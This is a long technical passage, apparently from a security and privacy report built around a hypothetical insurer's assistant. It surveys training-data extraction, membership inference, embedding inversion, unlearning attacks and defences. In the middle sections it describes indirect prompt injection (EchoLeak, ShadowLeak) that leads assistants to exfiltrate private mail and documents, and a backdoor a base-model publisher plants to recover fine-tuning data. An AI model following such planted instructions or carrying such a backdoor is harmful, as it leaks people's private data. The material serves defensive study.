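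For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens averages about 38 per cent per token, and no passage of the author's own unseen prose had a higher probability. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, only one window passed. When the researchers required scores 100,000 times higher than each threshold, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* fell to 55.6 per cent, so most of the result does not depend on borderline passages.

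An attacker who can only sample the model's output could not, in practice, recover much of this text. If a passage has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10⁻²¹, a 95 per cent chance requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic 100,000 attempts per passage, the attacker could recover 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7 per cent allowing for small errors. More than half of the book is therefore memorised but could not realistically be extracted by sampling. Cooper and colleagues propose to call a text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the matched comparison and an attacker could generate it within a realistic number of queries.

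The computation an attack needs also depends on the attacker's access. With token probabilities, an attacker can use beam search, which extends several promising continuations at once and drops the weakest at each step. In their beam-search paper, Cooper and colleagues used this method to find likely near-copies with about as much computation as generating 20 samples per passage. On OLMo 2 32B, it raised the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent. However, the search drops a passage if enough other continuations score higher, so it works best on text to which the model already assigns high probability.

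Private text is harder for an attacker to identify because, unlike a novel, it has no published copy to check the output against. An attacker who samples a claimant's letter 100,000 times has no obvious way to recognise the one correct version. A limit on queries makes this kind of attack harder still, but it does not hinder an expert who has access to the weights and wants to prove that the letter is in them. The insurer could therefore have a low risk of leaking a letter to customers and still be unable to deny that its model had memorised it.

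### Membership inference

An attacker who attempts membership inference already has the document and usually works from the model's token probabilities. The difficulty is again that some documents are easy to predict, and the strongest attacks deal with it by using a reference model that did not train on the document. As *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains, a text that both models find likely is merely easy, while a text that only the target finds likely suggests memorisation. For a document x of n tokens, a simple version of the score is

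score(x) = [log P_target(x) − log P_reference(x)] ÷ n

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) uses many reference models, some trained with the document and some without. The attacker records how well each model predicts the document, which gives a distribution of scores for each group. The attacker then calculates the ratio of the target model's score's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, where a ratio of 1 gives no evidence about whether the target was trained on the document.

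Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran this attack at a scale no attacker is likely to match. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for most attacks. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Under typical training conditions, with one pass over the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Ten passes over the data raised it from 0.573 to 0.797 for a model with 140 million weights.

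Success at membership inference did not imply success at extraction. Of the 1,000 texts that the membership inference attack ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were in the training set. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

Many earlier papers reported better results with attacks that needed much less computation. Most had taken older documents as training data and newer ones as unseen, so an attack could succeed by recognising when a document was written. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier that only counted words and never used the model. On one such benchmark, it identified 94.7 per cent of the training documents at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, far better than the best published attack. To avoid this flaw, *CheckMIABench* uses saved intermediate versions of open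 models. Developers shuffle training data, so the documents used just before and just after a version is saved come from the same distribution, but that version has seen only the earlier ones. In this fairer comparison, none of six published attacks did significantly better than chance on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

The same concern applies to the Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues, which also uses dates to separate training text from unseen text. The gap in dates is much smaller, at most a few years, but if entries from 2024 are harder to predict for reasons other than being unseen, the actual false-positive rate is higher than the reported one.

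*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with almost ideal conditions for an attacker. The researchers repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with some of the data replaced. They had matched 7,814 pairs of documents by subject, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The reference was the official model, which had seen the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

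The attack had an AUC of 0.767 on the 4,832 pairs in the main analysis, whose inserted documents the model saw only once. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, it detected only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents, or 8.8 per cent after an adjustment for how noisy each document's score was. These results used a perfect reference, which a real attacker would not have. The attack did nearly as well when the reference was a model trained on the same data in a different order, with an AUC of 0.745, but reached only 0.603 with an earlier public version of the model. The best attack without a reference had an AUC of 0.566.

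These rates make individual accusations unreliable when few of the documents tested were in the training data. Suppose an investigator screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. A 3.8 per cent detection rate finds about eight of them, while a 1 per cent false-positive rate wrongly flags 998 others. Fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct. If half of the documents had been in the training data, 79 per cent of flags would be correct.

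Evidence about a collection is much stronger than evidence about a single document, because the noise in individual scores partly averages out. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues could detect training on the inserted documents 80 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent significance level. An investigator would need unseen documents from the same field to make this comparison. Training on scientific papers also made similar papers that were never inserted more predictable, and this shift was larger than the effect of inserting a paper. Comparing a publisher's papers with unrelated text could therefore produce a false accusation.

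Repetition also helps the attacker. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the detection rate for scientific papers rose from 6 per cent after one exposure to 79 per cent after eight, although these figures are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs. Chat training removed little of the evidence, with 89 per cent of the average effect remaining after the full official procedure.

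The insurer's fine-tuned model is probably an easier target than any of these pretrained ones. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets for an attack that uses a reference model, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. On one dataset, the attack identified 19.8 per cent of the training texts at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs near 0.6.

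These attacks use token probabilities, which an assistant that returns only text does not provide. Differentially private training limits the attacks even when those probabilities are available. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a 1 per cent false-positive rate can detect any single training record at most 2.7 per cent of the time.

The insurer can also measure its own exposure more reliably than an outsider could. Before fine-tuning, its engineers can remove duplicates from the full set of claims letters and then set aside a random sample. The order matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, removing duplicates from only one group makes the two groups differ. The letters set aside are then properly matched controls, which the engineers can use for the conformal test and to measure how well a membership attack works on the finished model.

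## Recovering data from retrieval stores, embeddings and fine-tuned models

The insurer could leave its claims files out of the model's training and put them in a retrieval store that only staff can search. The weights would then contain nothing from the files, but the store would hold each passage as both text and an embedding. A thief could copy either version, and an attacker who cannot reach the store might still get an assistant to repeat the stored passages. If the insurer fine-tunes on the files instead, its adapter can leak them, and the supplier of the base model may have tampered with that model to make this easier.

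### Reconstructing a text from its embedding

An embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers that look meaningless. Companies that use an outside service to search their embeddings can send it only the numbers and keep the documents. This protects the documents only if nobody can turn the numbers back into text. A 2020 attack recovered roughly which words a text contained, but not their order. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered whole sentences in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*.

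Their attacker has an embedding and can query the encoder, the model that produced it. This is a realistic assumption, because many companies use the same few encoders. If φ is the encoder and e the stolen embedding, the attacker looks for the text x that maximises the cosine similarity

cos(φ(x), e) = φ(x) · e ÷ (‖φ(x)‖ ‖e‖)

The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Nobody can try every possible text, so the method, Vec2Text, uses two language models trained on millions of public texts and their embeddings. The first model guesses the text from the stolen embedding, and the attacker embeds that guess with the real encoder. The second model receives the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a corrected version. The attacker then embeds that version and repeats the correction, up to 50 times in the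 experiments.

One test sentence gave the name, birthplace and date of birth of a German glass artist. The first guess had the right name, the wrong town and a date that was 20 years out, with a similarity of 0.85. The fourth guess matched the original exactly. Most of the improvement came from embedding each new guess. After 50 rounds of correction, the attack recovered 52.0 per cent of a set of 32-token texts exactly, while a version that edited its guesses without embedding them recovered 4.2 per cent.

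The best results came from following several candidate corrections at once and keeping those closest to the target. The last column below is the F1 score, which measures how well the recovered tokens match the originals, regardless of order. A score of 100 is a perfect match.

| Encoder and texts | Average length | Exact recovery, first guess | Exact recovery, after correction | Token F1, after correction |
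|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 0.0% | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages | 32 tokens | 0.0% | 60.9% | 96 |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages | 81 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% | 84 |

Longer texts are harder to recover because an embedding has the same number of entries whether it represents a sentence or a page. The attack's F1 score was only 51.5 on 128-token news passages from outside its training data. Morris and colleagues did not test passages of several hundred tokens, which are common in retrieval stores.

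A partial reconstruction can still expose someone. The researchers also attacked embeddings of clinical notes that had been cut to 32 tokens, with the patients' names replaced by invented ones. They recovered only 26 per cent of the notes exactly but 89 per cent of the full names, even though they had trained the attack on Wikipedia. A claims note that begins with the claimant's name and injury would be a similar target.

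In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with the published attack models and largely confirmed the results, including the sensitivity to length. They also recovered some password-like strings, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture.

Newer encoders are vulnerable too. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the same kind of attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. The OpenAI version took about 62 hours to train on five graphics processors. They tested the attack on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, with at most five rounds of correction. Ignoring differences in capitalisation and surrounding spaces, they recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related prompts from the OpenAI embeddings and 31.6 per cent from the Mistral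 ones. For Wikipedia passages, the figures were 14.4 and 9.9 per cent.

The health-related texts were medical prompts, many probably in stock phrasing, not patient records. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how many of them the attack could have guessed without the embedding, and they trained each attack only once. Their recovery rates for GTR-base, between 6.0 and 14.8 per cent, are far below the 92 per cent reported in 2023, which came from different texts and a much longer search. Recovery rates therefore depend heavily on the texts and the attacker's effort, and a low rate does not show that an encoder is safe. The prompts are relevant to the insurer because they are about as long as its customers' questions. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks on retrieval systems, notes that inversion can expose users' queries as well as stored documents.

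Claims files also contain scanned forms, which some systems index as page images with several vectors for each page. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) tests an attack that trains a model to rebuild pages from such an index. The researchers used each rebuilt page as a search query to check whether it identified its source. For one retrieval model, the search ranked the original page first for 70.2 per cent of rebuilt pages, compared with 15.4 per cent for a nearest-neighbour baseline. The rebuilt pages contained only 7.9 per cent of the original words, fewer than the baseline's 22.3 per cent. For another retrieval model, an attack trained on the same collections identified 98.9 per cent of pages and recovered 55.5 per cent of the words. The choice of retrieval model can therefore affect whether someone who steals an index learns only which form a page matches or also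 recovers much of its text.

### Embeddings from an unknown encoder

Keeping an encoder secret does not necessarily protect a company's embeddings. Vec2Text needs access to the encoder that produced them, because two encoders give the same sentence completely different numbers. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* by translating embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one.

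The vec2vec method relies on different encoders placing texts in similar positions relative to one another. If one encoder places two letters about burst pipes close together and far from a letter about whiplash, another encoder probably will too. The attacker takes the stolen embeddings and a second set, made from other texts with a known encoder. A neural network then learns a translation F₁ from the stolen embeddings' space to the known encoder's space, and a translation F₂ back. Training pushes translated embeddings to resemble real ones from the target encoder, to keep similar distances from one another, and to return close to where they started when translated back, so that F₂(F₁(u)) ≈ u for every stolen embedding u. It does not use pairs of embeddings of the same text.

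Jha and colleagues trained models to translate embeddings between five text encoders, using embeddings of Wikipedia-based text. They tested each translation by checking whether the correct embedding was the closest to it among 8,192 candidates. On similar text, it was the closest in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of encoders. On medical records, it was the closest in 60 per cent of cases or fewer for 18 of the 20 pairs, and in 1 per cent for two of them.

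The researchers also tried to infer diseases from the translated embeddings of medical records. For each record, they chose the ten closest of 2,673 descriptions. When the translation was between encoders built on different underlying models, at least one of the ten was correct for 9 to 36 per cent of records. With the right encoder and no translation, the figure was at least 76 per cent.

The most quoted result is that the attack revealed information about as many as 80 per cent of emails. This figure is for the best pairs of encoders on a sample of 50 Enron emails, with GPT-4o judging whether each reconstruction revealed anything about the original. One email to John about a day's trades was reconstructed as a vague sentence that mentioned "John G" and future transactions. A thief may be able to use such a reconstruction to decide which emails to pursue, but it is much weaker evidence than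 an exact match.

The attack also requires a lot of stolen data. In one test, the correct candidate ranked first 1 per cent of the time with 10,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder, and 81 per cent of the time with 50,000. A store of policy documents might be too small for the attack, while years of claims correspondence could easily exceed 50,000 passages.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, says that vec2vec needs a lot of computation and is unstable, and Jha and colleagues had to choose the best of several training runs. Mini-vec2vec groups each set of embeddings into clusters, matches the clusters by their distances from one another, and fits a linear map between the two spaces. It matched or exceeded vec2vec's alignment quality, ran on an ordinary processor, and used 60,000 embeddings instead of 2 million. In a later comparison, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) also found that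 mini-vec2vec's alignment was nearly perfect on average. Dar assumes that both sets of texts come from the same distribution, so an attacker would need a large collection of text that resembles claims letters. Even with good alignment, the quality of the reconstructed text depends on the inversion method used afterwards.

An attacker who can identify and query the encoder does not need translation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs only query access to the encoder, without a trained inversion model or any leaked text. A general-purpose language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. An insurer that uses a popular commercial encoder should assume that a thief can query it too.

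### Getting an assistant to repeat stored documents

An attacker may be able to extract data from a retrieval store without stealing the store itself. The system adds the passages it retrieves to the prompt so that the model can quote, summarise or translate them in its answer. A user can exploit this with a message that steers the search towards a subject and asks the model to reproduce the results. By repeating this with different subjects, the user can collect a large part of the store.

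If each search returns five passages and the store holds 10,000, a complete copy takes at least 2,000 queries, and more in practice because the results overlap. The attack does not rely on memorisation, so deduplicating the training data or training with differential privacy does not stop it. The user can recover only passages that the system retrieves for that user. Copying a store of published policy documents does little harm, but in a store of claims files, one search on a common surname could return details of several strangers' injuries.

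In another version of the attack, an outsider places instructions where an authorised user's assistant will read them. Attackers could use this technique, called indirect prompt injection, to exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a company's email and documents. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world "zero-click" exploit of its kind, meaning that the victim does not have to open or click anything.

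The security firm Aim Security discovered the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers sent an email that caused Copilot to retrieve other data and encode it in a request that an outsider could observe. The attack put at risk any organisational content Copilot could reach. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers.

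A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected the Deep Research tool in ChatGPT when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. An attacker could send the user an email with hidden instructions for the tool to find sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside address. Because OpenAI's servers sent the data, the victim's computer and company network might have no record of it. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

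Both attacks combined text from a stranger, access to private data and a way to send information out. An insurer's claims department receives emails from claimants, garages and solicitors. Its assistant has the same combination if it can read those emails, search the claims store and load web links.

### Extracting fine-tuning data

Most extraction experiments use models that write from left to right, so the attacker supplies the beginning of a text and asks for the rest. Diffusion language models instead start with a text in which some or all tokens are hidden and fill in the gaps in any order. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, investigated whether this gives an attacker more ways to recover fine-tuning data.

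They fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with five passes over each of two datasets. One dataset contained 10,000 general texts and the other 10,000 Enron messages. For some versions they updated all the weights, and for others they trained only a LoRA adapter. They then took 100-token extracts from the fine-tuning data, revealed 50 tokens of each, varying which ones, and asked the model for the other 50. They tried to recover email addresses from the Enron messages.

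| Model and training | Exact texts, beginning revealed | Exact texts, both ends revealed | Email addresses, beginning revealed | Email addresses, both ends revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, all weights | 0.18% | 0.41% | 1.95% | 6.33% |
| LLaDA, adapter | 0.29% | 0.72% | 0.51% | 4.55% |
| Dream, all weights | 0.04% | 0.14% | 0.26% | 0.93% |
| Dream, adapter | 0.17% | 0.34% | 0.41% | 2.70% |

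Revealing both ends at least doubled the rate in every row but still recovered few whole texts. The adapters leaked more exact texts than full fine-tuning did in both models, and more email addresses in Dream. This contrasts with Wang and Li's earlier finding that LoRA greatly reduced memorisation, so the insurer cannot assume that an adapter is safer just because it has fewer trainable weights.

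The rates were much higher when the researchers hid only the email address or phone number and revealed all the text around it. This simulates an attacker who has a redacted copy of the training data, perhaps from a court case. From LLaDA with all its weights fine-tuned, they recovered 40.5 per cent of the email addresses and 28.9 per cent of the phone numbers exactly. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 1.4 and 0.3 per cent, so the model had learned nearly all of these details from the Enron messages. For Dream, the rates after the same fine-tuning were 10.8 and 35.8 per cent. Wang and Asokan do not report this test for the adapters.

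Conventional models can leak as much. Researchers recovered 35.9 per cent of the email addresses from Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the same messages, when they supplied only the text before the gap. The rate rose to 49.9 per cent when they sampled 16 answers and used the text after the gap to choose among them. An insurer that releases redacted claims letters in a lawsuit could therefore help somebody recover the missing details from its model, whichever type it uses.

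Diffusion language models also let an attacker recover a prompt from its response. After fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, LLaDA reproduced 3.36 per cent of the tested prompts exactly when given only the response, and Dream reproduced 1.78 per cent. In a separate test, further chat training made email addresses harder to recover from LLaDA but had little effect on the recovery of phone numbers.

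The base model in these experiments had not been tampered with. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an attack by the organisation that publishes the base model. Before release, the publisher trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by reproducing the queries it saw in fine-tuning. This behaviour survives when a customer downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private data. The publisher can then recover the queries in that data with only black-box access, by sending the secret instruction to the customer's finished system.

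The publisher only has to find a system built on its model, and developers often name their base model when they release their own. It does not need to break into the customer's network or see the adapter. The attack recovers the inputs in the training pairs. If the insurer trains its assistant to summarise claims letters, the attack recovers the letters.

### Defences for each component

The most important defence for the retrieval store is to check the user's permissions before the search. The database should take the user's identity from the login and search only the files that this person may read. A claims handler then gets passages only from her own cases, and the public assistant gets none from the claims store. An instruction in the system prompt not to discuss other people's claims is much weaker, because the retrieved text is already in the prompt and a user may persuade the model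 to ignore the instruction.

Some systems try to build permissions into the embeddings by transforming them differently for each access policy, so that only a query with the matching transformation finds them. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) points out that an attacker might learn the transformation well enough to forge a query without ever recovering an original embedding. Strong resistance to inversion in a test therefore does not prove that such a system keeps unauthorised users out. An ordinary permission check in the database avoids this problem.

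Permission checks limit how much data an attacker can reach through one assistant, but they would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the assistant was working for a user entitled to read the data. To block the other steps of such an attack, the insurer can stop the assistant from loading outside links or sending messages without approval, and keep incoming email out of any conversation in which the assistant also searches claims files.

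Embeddings need the same protection as the text they represent. Morris and colleagues conclude this, as do Elaasar and Lopes. The insurer should encrypt them, restrict who can copy them, and cover them in its contract with any outside search service. When it deletes a letter and its embeddings, it must also delete the copies in backups. These measures take administrative work but do not affect search quality.

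Adding random noise to each embedding makes inversion harder, but too much noise ruins the search. Morris and colleagues measured both effects for GTR-base on 32-token texts. They scored reconstruction with BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. They scored search with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant results appear near the top of the first ten and has a maximum of 1.

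| Noise level | Reconstruction (BLEU) | Search quality (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4 | 0.302 |
| 0.001 | 72.3 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

At a noise level of 0.01, reconstruction fell by 87 per cent and search quality by only 2 per cent. However, the researchers trained the attack on clean embeddings, and one trained on noisy embeddings might do better. Even when the BLEU score is low, an attacker might still be able to tell what kind of injury a letter describes. The insurer should add the noise once and store the result. If it adds fresh noise every time it embeds the same letter, an attacker who collects n versions can average them and reduce the noise by a factor of √n.

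Several other changes to the embeddings are easy to try. Seputis and colleagues found that storing each number with lower precision reduced reconstruction while preserving search quality, and they consider this simpler than adding noise. For indexes of page images, shuffling the order of each page's vectors cut the identification rate from 70.2 to 0.6 per cent, though an attacker who estimated the original positions raised it to 11.2 per cent. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number is useless because, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes, an attacker can undo it by scaling every embedding to the same length.

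More complex secret transformations do better against standard attacks. In *Transform Before You Query* (2025), one reduced the BLEU score of Vec2Text from 52.5 to at most 2.6, while retrieval accuracy fell by about 1 per cent. But *SHARD* (2026) warns that newer attacks can align an unknown embedding space with a known one, which weakens any defence that relies only on hiding the space's orientation. The insurer could use such a transformation as an extra layer, but would still have to protect the embeddings as if they were text.

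Before fine-tuning, the insurer should check where the base model comes from. Comparing the downloaded file with the publisher's checksum (a short code computed from the file) reveals changes made after publication, such as a tampered copy on another website. This check does not help if the publisher planted the behaviour. Testing is also inconclusive, because the insurer does not know the secret instruction. The choice of publisher matters because one with a reputation and a legal presence has more to lose from such an attack, but this gives no technical guarantee.

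Differentially private fine-tuning limits the influence of any single record. This limit holds for any starting weights that were fixed without access to the claims files, including those of a tampered base model. The method usually makes the model less accurate.

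## Deletion requests that erase something else

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. According to *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), experts widely regard retraining from scratch as the most compliant way to apply this right to a model, but it is very expensive. Approximate unlearning is cheaper but can also change what the model has learned about other subjects.

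*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows, with its Proxy Unlearning Attack, that an attacker could exploit this side effect. The attacker asks a provider to remove certain named entities, such as people, companies or diseases, and the provider's rules allow these removals. The attacker has chosen these entities, called proxies, because removing them will damage the model's knowledge of a target that no request mentions. For example, a rival of the insurer could try to make a model misdescribe the insurer's brand. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) summarises other abuses of deletion, including planting backdoors and degrading a model as a whole.

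### Why removing one entity can damage another

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents an entity as a list of a few thousand numbers. It has to distinguish far more people, places and ideas than there are numbers in the list, so it cannot give each one a separate direction in the space of possible lists. Many of them share directions, which researchers call superposition.

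The effect on unlearning is easiest to see in a single layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Let h_u be the representation of the entity to be removed, and let g be the direction in which the layer's output must move to make the model forget it. An unlearning step of size η changes the matrix by ΔW = η g h_uᵀ. The output for another entity, with representation h_v, then moves by

ΔW h_v = η (h_u · h_v) g

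If both representations have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the second entity's output moves 90 per cent as far as the first's. If the representations are at right angles, the second entity's output does not move. A real model has many layers with non-linear steps between them, so this calculation is only a guide.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) used this kind of overlap to explain why models deteriorate when developers edit many individual facts one after another. Li and colleagues measure it in a similar way. Their program puts two names into the same set of questions and reads the model's representation of each name at every layer. All representations in a language model point in broadly similar directions, so most pairs would look alike under plain cosine similarity. The program therefore rescales the representations so that the directions common to all entities no longer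 dominate, a step called whitening, and then computes the cosine similarity. A score near 1 means the two entities share much more than most pairs do.

The researchers tested the attack with two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It changes the weights to raise the loss, −log p(y|x), on a text y that the model should no longer produce after the prompt x. This loss has no upper limit, so the method keeps pushing after the model has forgotten the text, which can damage the rest of the model. Negative preference optimisation treats the text as an example of a bad answer and compares its current probability, p, with its probability under the original model, p₀. It minimises

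(2/β) log(1 + rβ), where rβ = [p(y|x) ÷ p₀(y|x)]^β

and β is a positive setting. Its push against the text equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2rβ ÷ (1 + rβ). At the start p equals p₀, so the factor is 1 and the two methods act identically. With β = 1, the factor is down to 0.18 by the time the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value.

### What the experiment measured

Li and colleagues attacked two models with public weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They drew the proxies from a pool of up to 100,000 entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The targets came from three other collections, which cover general facts (CounterFact), biomedical terms (UMLS) and social groups (SBIC). They asked the model what each entity is, what category it belongs to and what it is associated with. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers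 used only entities the model could answer questions about before the attack.

The table gives the average scores before and after unlearning by gradient ascent.

| Model and subject | Targets, never requested | Proxies, requested | Unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, general facts | 0.842 → 0.498 | 0.830 → 0.377 | 0.760 → 0.588 |
| Llama, biomedical terms | 0.830 → 0.505 | 0.810 → 0.522 | 0.743 → 0.670 |
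| Llama, social groups | 0.850 → 0.281 | 0.787 → 0.382 | 0.743 → 0.650 |
| Qwen, general facts | 0.840 → 0.695 | 0.828 → 0.670 | 0.725 → 0.648 |
| Qwen, biomedical terms | 0.925 → 0.683 | 0.828 → 0.718 | 0.735 → 0.685 |
| Qwen, social groups | 0.899 → 0.623 | 0.817 → 0.635 | 0.732 → 0.678 |

Across both models, all three subjects and both unlearning methods, the targets fell by an average of 0.331 and unrelated entities by 0.082. Requests to delete the same number of randomly chosen entities lowered the targets by 0.052. In eight of the twelve combinations, the targets lost more than the proxies that the model was supposed to forget. Negative preference optimisation, the gentler unlearning method, did not protect the targets, which fell by an average of 0.345, compared with 0.317 under gradient ascent.

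Li and colleagues matched the random requests to the proxy requests by size, but not by how thoroughly the model forgot the requested entities, which weakens the comparison. Proxies chosen for their overlap with the same targets may also overlap with one another, so that their updates add up, while updates for random entities partly cancel out. Some of the difference could then come from stronger unlearning in general. A fairer control would have continued the random removals until the model had forgotten those entities as thoroughly as it forgot the proxies.

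A provider cannot avoid the damage simply by unlearning less. In a separate test on Llama and social groups, the damage to the targets rose with the removal that the provider wanted. One pass of gradient ascent lowered the targets by 0.066 and the proxies by 0.033, while eight passes lowered them by 0.855 and 0.800.

### How selective the damage was

Li and colleagues describe the damage as selective. The evidence for this is weakest for general facts on Llama with gradient ascent, where scores for unrelated entities fell by 0.172, half as much as scores for the targets. The researchers also measured the damaged model's loss on its original answers, which is higher when the model is less likely to repeat them. For unrelated entities, the loss averaged 30.7 per token, whereas choosing at random from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give 11.8. A few badly broken answers may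 account for much of the 30.7 average, but the attack clearly also harmed answers about entities it did not target. With negative preference optimisation instead of gradient ascent, the loss was 3.3.

The researchers attribute the fall in unrelated entities to the unlearning method rather than the choice of proxies. Their control supports this for Qwen, where unrelated entities fell by an average of 0.068 after the attack and 0.050 after random requests, but not for Llama, where the averages were 0.097 and 0.005. The best evidence of a targeted effect comes from social groups on Llama with negative preference optimisation, where the targets fell by 0.536 and unrelated entities by 0.083.

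The attack also depends on the deletion request looking harmless. The names of proxies and targets shared few letter sequences, with an average overlap of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their similarity in meaning, measured with embeddings of the names, was 0.657. Li and colleagues call this moderate, but they give no figure for random pairs, so that description is hard to judge.

Other research suggests that removing a subject usually does the most damage to closely related ones. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for removing hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B. With every method, accuracy fell most on questions close to the removed subject and less on more distant ones. Both findings can be true, because a few distant subjects can be badly affected even if the average damage fades with distance. A reviewer who checks requests for related subjects might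 therefore catch some attacks but could not rely on catching them all.

### Choosing proxies without access to the weights

An attacker who cannot read a model's weights can estimate the overlaps on a related public model, called a surrogate. Li and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 3B as a surrogate for the 7B model. The targets then fell by 0.090 to 0.168, compared with 0.145 to 0.358 when the researchers measured the overlaps on the 7B model itself. The average fall with the surrogate was 0.123, about half the fall with direct access and twice the fall with random requests. The smallest fall, 0.090, was for biomedical terms with negative preference optimisation, where random requests caused a fall of 0.085.

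Using a 14B surrogate worked nearly as well as direct access, with an average fall of 0.221. But both surrogates belonged to the same family as the model under attack, so the results do not show that the attack would work on a commercial model whose developer has not published a closely related model.

### False answers that a narrow check misses

The damaged models often gave confident answers about the wrong thing. One described Australia as a 2008 science fiction film, Italian as a programming language, and death as a video game in the Tony Hawk skateboarding series. When asked to describe Nintendo as a medical technology company, the original model refused, but the damaged one complied and cited the Wii Balance Board. When asked for the effect of a mutation, the original model explained that sickle cell protects against malaria. After the attack, the model gave sickle cell anaemia as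 an example of a neutral mutation.

These are single answers that the researchers selected and shortened. Some are obviously wrong, such as the reply to "What is Nintendo?", which repeated the word "known" over and over. A wrong medical definition is more dangerous because people who ask for one often cannot recognise the mistake. If the insurer's assistant misdescribes an illness to a customer buying travel cover, she may fail to declare a condition she has, and the insurer may later refuse her claim.

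A provider that checks a removal will normally test the model on the entities in the request. Scores on those entities have fallen, so the removal passes. The check omits the target because nothing in the request indicates what the target is. Li and colleagues assume this outcome and did not run such a check. On Qwen, the proxies still scored between 0.618 and 0.718 after unlearning, so a strict provider might well decide that the removal had failed. It would then probably continue unlearning, damaging the target further.

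### Damage without an attacker

Honest deletion requests can cause similar errors. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They removed 50 harmful texts, on subjects such as weapons and drug abuse, from Mistral 7B, then asked harmless questions based on keywords from those texts. After unlearning with a form of gradient ascent, 75.2 per cent of the model's answers received the lowest possible mark, compared with 31.7 per cent after negative preference optimisation and none before unlearning.

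The loss barely showed on standard tests. Accuracy on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, fell from 53.5 to 51.6 per cent with gradient ascent and did not fall with negative preference optimisation. The damage occurred even though both methods also trained the model on harmless text to preserve its other knowledge.

Ko and colleagues also report that up to 98.7 per cent of questions in a second set received the lowest mark. They trained a program to find questions that the unlearned model would answer badly and kept the ones that produced the worst answers. The figure therefore shows that such failures exist and that a program can find them, but not how often a customer would come across one.

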